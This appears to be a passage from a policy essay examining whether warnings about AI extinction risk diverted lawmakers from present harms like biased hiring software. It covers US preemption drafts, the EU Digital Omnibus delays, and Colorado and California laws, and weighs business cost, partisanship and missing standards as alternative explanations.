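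Congress came closer to the exchange that critics fear in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft that combined audits of frontier developers with a three-year block on state laws about AI development. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that unions and consumer advocates objected, and that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group also criticized the plan, saying it did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI.

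On September 14, six days after Jacob Coxon's posts, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a similar bargain in the Senate. Negotiators wanted to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but their draft would also have overridden state AI laws. If Congress had passed such a bill with a broad override, a law motivated by fear of advanced AI could have removed a state's protections against biased software. This would be the most direct form of diversion, because legislators would have given up a present-harm provision in exchange for a frontier-safety measure.

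The federal government has not overridden state AI laws so far, and none of the three main federal proposals of December 2026 would override stronger state laws. EPIC has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The pressure for an override came before the alarm of September and was strongest when the administration was dismissing the danger. Extinction warnings gave supporters of an override something to offer in exchange for it, but also brought safety groups into the coalition that opposed the trade.

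### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU made the clearest distinction between the two kinds of rule. Its Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. Duties for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits were delayed 16 months, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules were delayed a year, to August 2, 2028.

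The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the delay. It says that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the law, and that keeping the original start date would have raised companies' costs unjustifiably. The preamble also discusses paperwork for small firms, competitiveness and innovation, but it does not mention extinction or loss of control.

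The Omnibus left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, as the law firm Steptoe confirms. On August 2, 2026, when employers' duties would have begun, the European Commission gained the power to demand information from the makers of these models, examine the models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Because the Omnibus had postponed the employers' duties, job applicants in the EU whom hiring software rejected that week had no new protection under the high-risk rules.

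The delay also has a lasting effect, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 can keep selling new copies to employers after the duties begin, so the delay can exempt another 16 months of products.

Critics can cite this contrast as strong evidence for their view. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They got a delay only for the high-risk systems, though the Commission could have chosen to delay the rules for general-purpose models instead.

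There is a practical explanation, though. The rules for general-purpose models apply to few companies and have a single enforcer. Their code of practice was ready a few weeks before the duties took effect. The high-risk rules apply to many kinds of organizations. They also need standards that did not exist and authorities in 27 countries, some of which had not set theirs up.

Enforcement of the rules on AI models may also be gentler than the list of powers suggests. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical conversations with companies the first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where those conversations are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the job.

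The Omnibus also added protections. It bans systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, and it lets more organizations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias when no other data will do. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits, which is similar to the Dutch benefits system. But the provision does not require organizations to look for bias. The Omnibus also extended the Commission's role to many AI products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a company sells a hiring tool, the Commission staff who supervise its model may eventually supervise the tool as well.

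### When officials stopped talking about extinction

These cases allow a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. If talk of extinction displaces present harms, present harms should gain when officials drop the subject. Many did so in 2025. Vance dismissed safety in Paris, Trump's orders were about dominance, and Kyle took the word out of his institute's name. The results look like this:

| Place | Officials' talk of catastrophe in 2025 | Present-harm provisions, January 2025 to July 2026 | Frontier-safety measures in the same period |
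|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Fell sharply | Lost Biden's order; attack on state anti-bias laws | Lost the reporting duty; kept a testing center |
| Britain | Fell, but did not stop | Institute dropped bias; added fraud and child abuse | Testing continued as security work |
| Colorado | Never prominent | Delayed, then lost the duty to prevent discrimination | None to lose |
| EU | Less prominent than in 2023 | High-risk duties delayed; new ban on sexual deepfakes | On schedule |
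| California | Continued | New rules on hiring, chatbots and deepfakes; SB 7 vetoed | SB 53 adopted |

Rules against present harms did not gain ground where officials stopped talking about extinction. They lost the most ground in Washington, where the tone changed most sharply, and did best in California, where legislators kept worrying about catastrophe and passed a law about it. The timing also fits badly with the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Colorado passed its law, and the EU its AI Act, in the year after the extinction statement, and the retreats came later, after talk of extinction had faded.

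The test is weaker than it looks, because officials who stopped talking about extinction often did so as part of a general turn against regulation. In a hypothetical country, extinction talk keeps two present-harm rules from passing each year. A new government drops the subject and has time to pass those two rules, but it also abolishes five others because it dislikes regulation. The country ends up with three fewer rules, even though critics were right that extinction talk had been holding up two. California has the opposite problem, since its legislators favor regulating technology in general.

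Warnings about existential risk could also have had a delayed effect that is easy to miss. The institutions that governments created in 2023 kept working on frontier models after ministers stopped giving speeches about them. In Britain and the EU, work on present harms may still have been competing with an organization that the warnings helped to build.

The timing makes talk of extinction an unlikely main cause of these repeals, vetoes and delays, though it doesn't rule out a modest diversion of attention from present harms. A better test would be a case in which officials lost interest in extinction risk for a reason unrelated to regulation, such as new evidence that the danger was small, and then had the same staff and budget available for other work, but no such case occurred in 2025.

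### The race for powerful AI

Critics reply to the point about timing that officials may have stopped talking about extinction but still believe in an all-powerful machine. On this view, the warnings about extinction helped start a race between nations, and rules on bias became obstacles in that race.

The American documents do contain such language. In Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, Trump wrote that leadership in AI would promote American "dominance across many domains". Shumate cited the race as an argument against Colorado's law. The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, writes of a "global race" in the same passage where it praises the revocation of Biden's order. Critics had predicted in 2023 that governments would respond to claims about AI's power while ignoring the warnings about its danger, and the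 revocation of the reporting duty for frontier models is roughly consistent with that prediction.

But the reply is a different hypothesis, in which the cause is belief in AI's power. Salespeople, investors and generals spread that belief without mentioning extinction. The US government was planning for AI competition with China by 2021, two years before the pause letter. To connect the race to the warnings, critics would need evidence that officials came to see AI as important because of people who feared extinction, such as a White House memo citing the extinction statement as proof of the stakes. The public orders contain no such reference.

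The AI race also explains only some of the retreats. Polis and his colleagues worried about Colorado's own companies and about differences between states. Newsom objected to burdens on businesses that use harmless tools, and European legislators cited missing standards. Even in the Colorado lawsuit, the department's officials objected to anti-discrimination policy as well as raising the AI race, and only their objection to that policy explains why they chose to challenge that law.

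### Cost, party and missing standards

Simpler causes cover more of the record, though no single one covers all of it:

| Cause | Where officials gave it as a reason | What it does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and burden on business | Colorado, California, the EU | Why Trump singled out rules on discrimination |
| Partisan opposition to anti-bias rules | Trump's orders, the Justice Department's case | Retreats by Democrats in Colorado and California, and by the EU |
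| Missing standards and authorities | The EU | Anything in the United States or Britain |

The cost of complying with the rules explains the most cases. Companies complained about it before almost every retreat, and the officials who gave way usually repeated their arguments. Cost also explains the veto of the frontier bill, which distraction from present harms does not. Business groups have always opposed costly rules in every field, so critics who blame the industry for these retreats are largely right. The record shows that companies asked and officials agreed, which is enough to support the critics' charge, since companies did not need to raise fears of existential risk first.

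Party explains which rules were targeted in Washington. The America First Policy Institute wanted a federal law to distinguish protections for children and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". People who take that position will regulate some present harms but object specifically to discrimination rules. The votes in Colorado suggest the same division. The House passed the 2024 law by 41 to 22, largely along party lines, according to TSS Colorado's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. The replacement, which dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, passed by 57 to 6. Idaho's bill on pretrial software had followed the same course in 2019. Colorado's replacement was also cheaper for business, so the votes alone cannot separate the effect of party from that of cost.

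Europe's delay is the hardest of these cases to attribute to talk of extinction, and its explanation is the easiest to check. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Companies and national standards organizations supply most of the experts who write such standards, while a separate group drafted the code for general-purpose models, so canceling the code would not have given the standards committees more members. It might have freed some Commission staff to press the committees. Records of how those staff divided their time between 2023 and 2025 would show whether work on frontier models delayed the rules on hiring and benefits.
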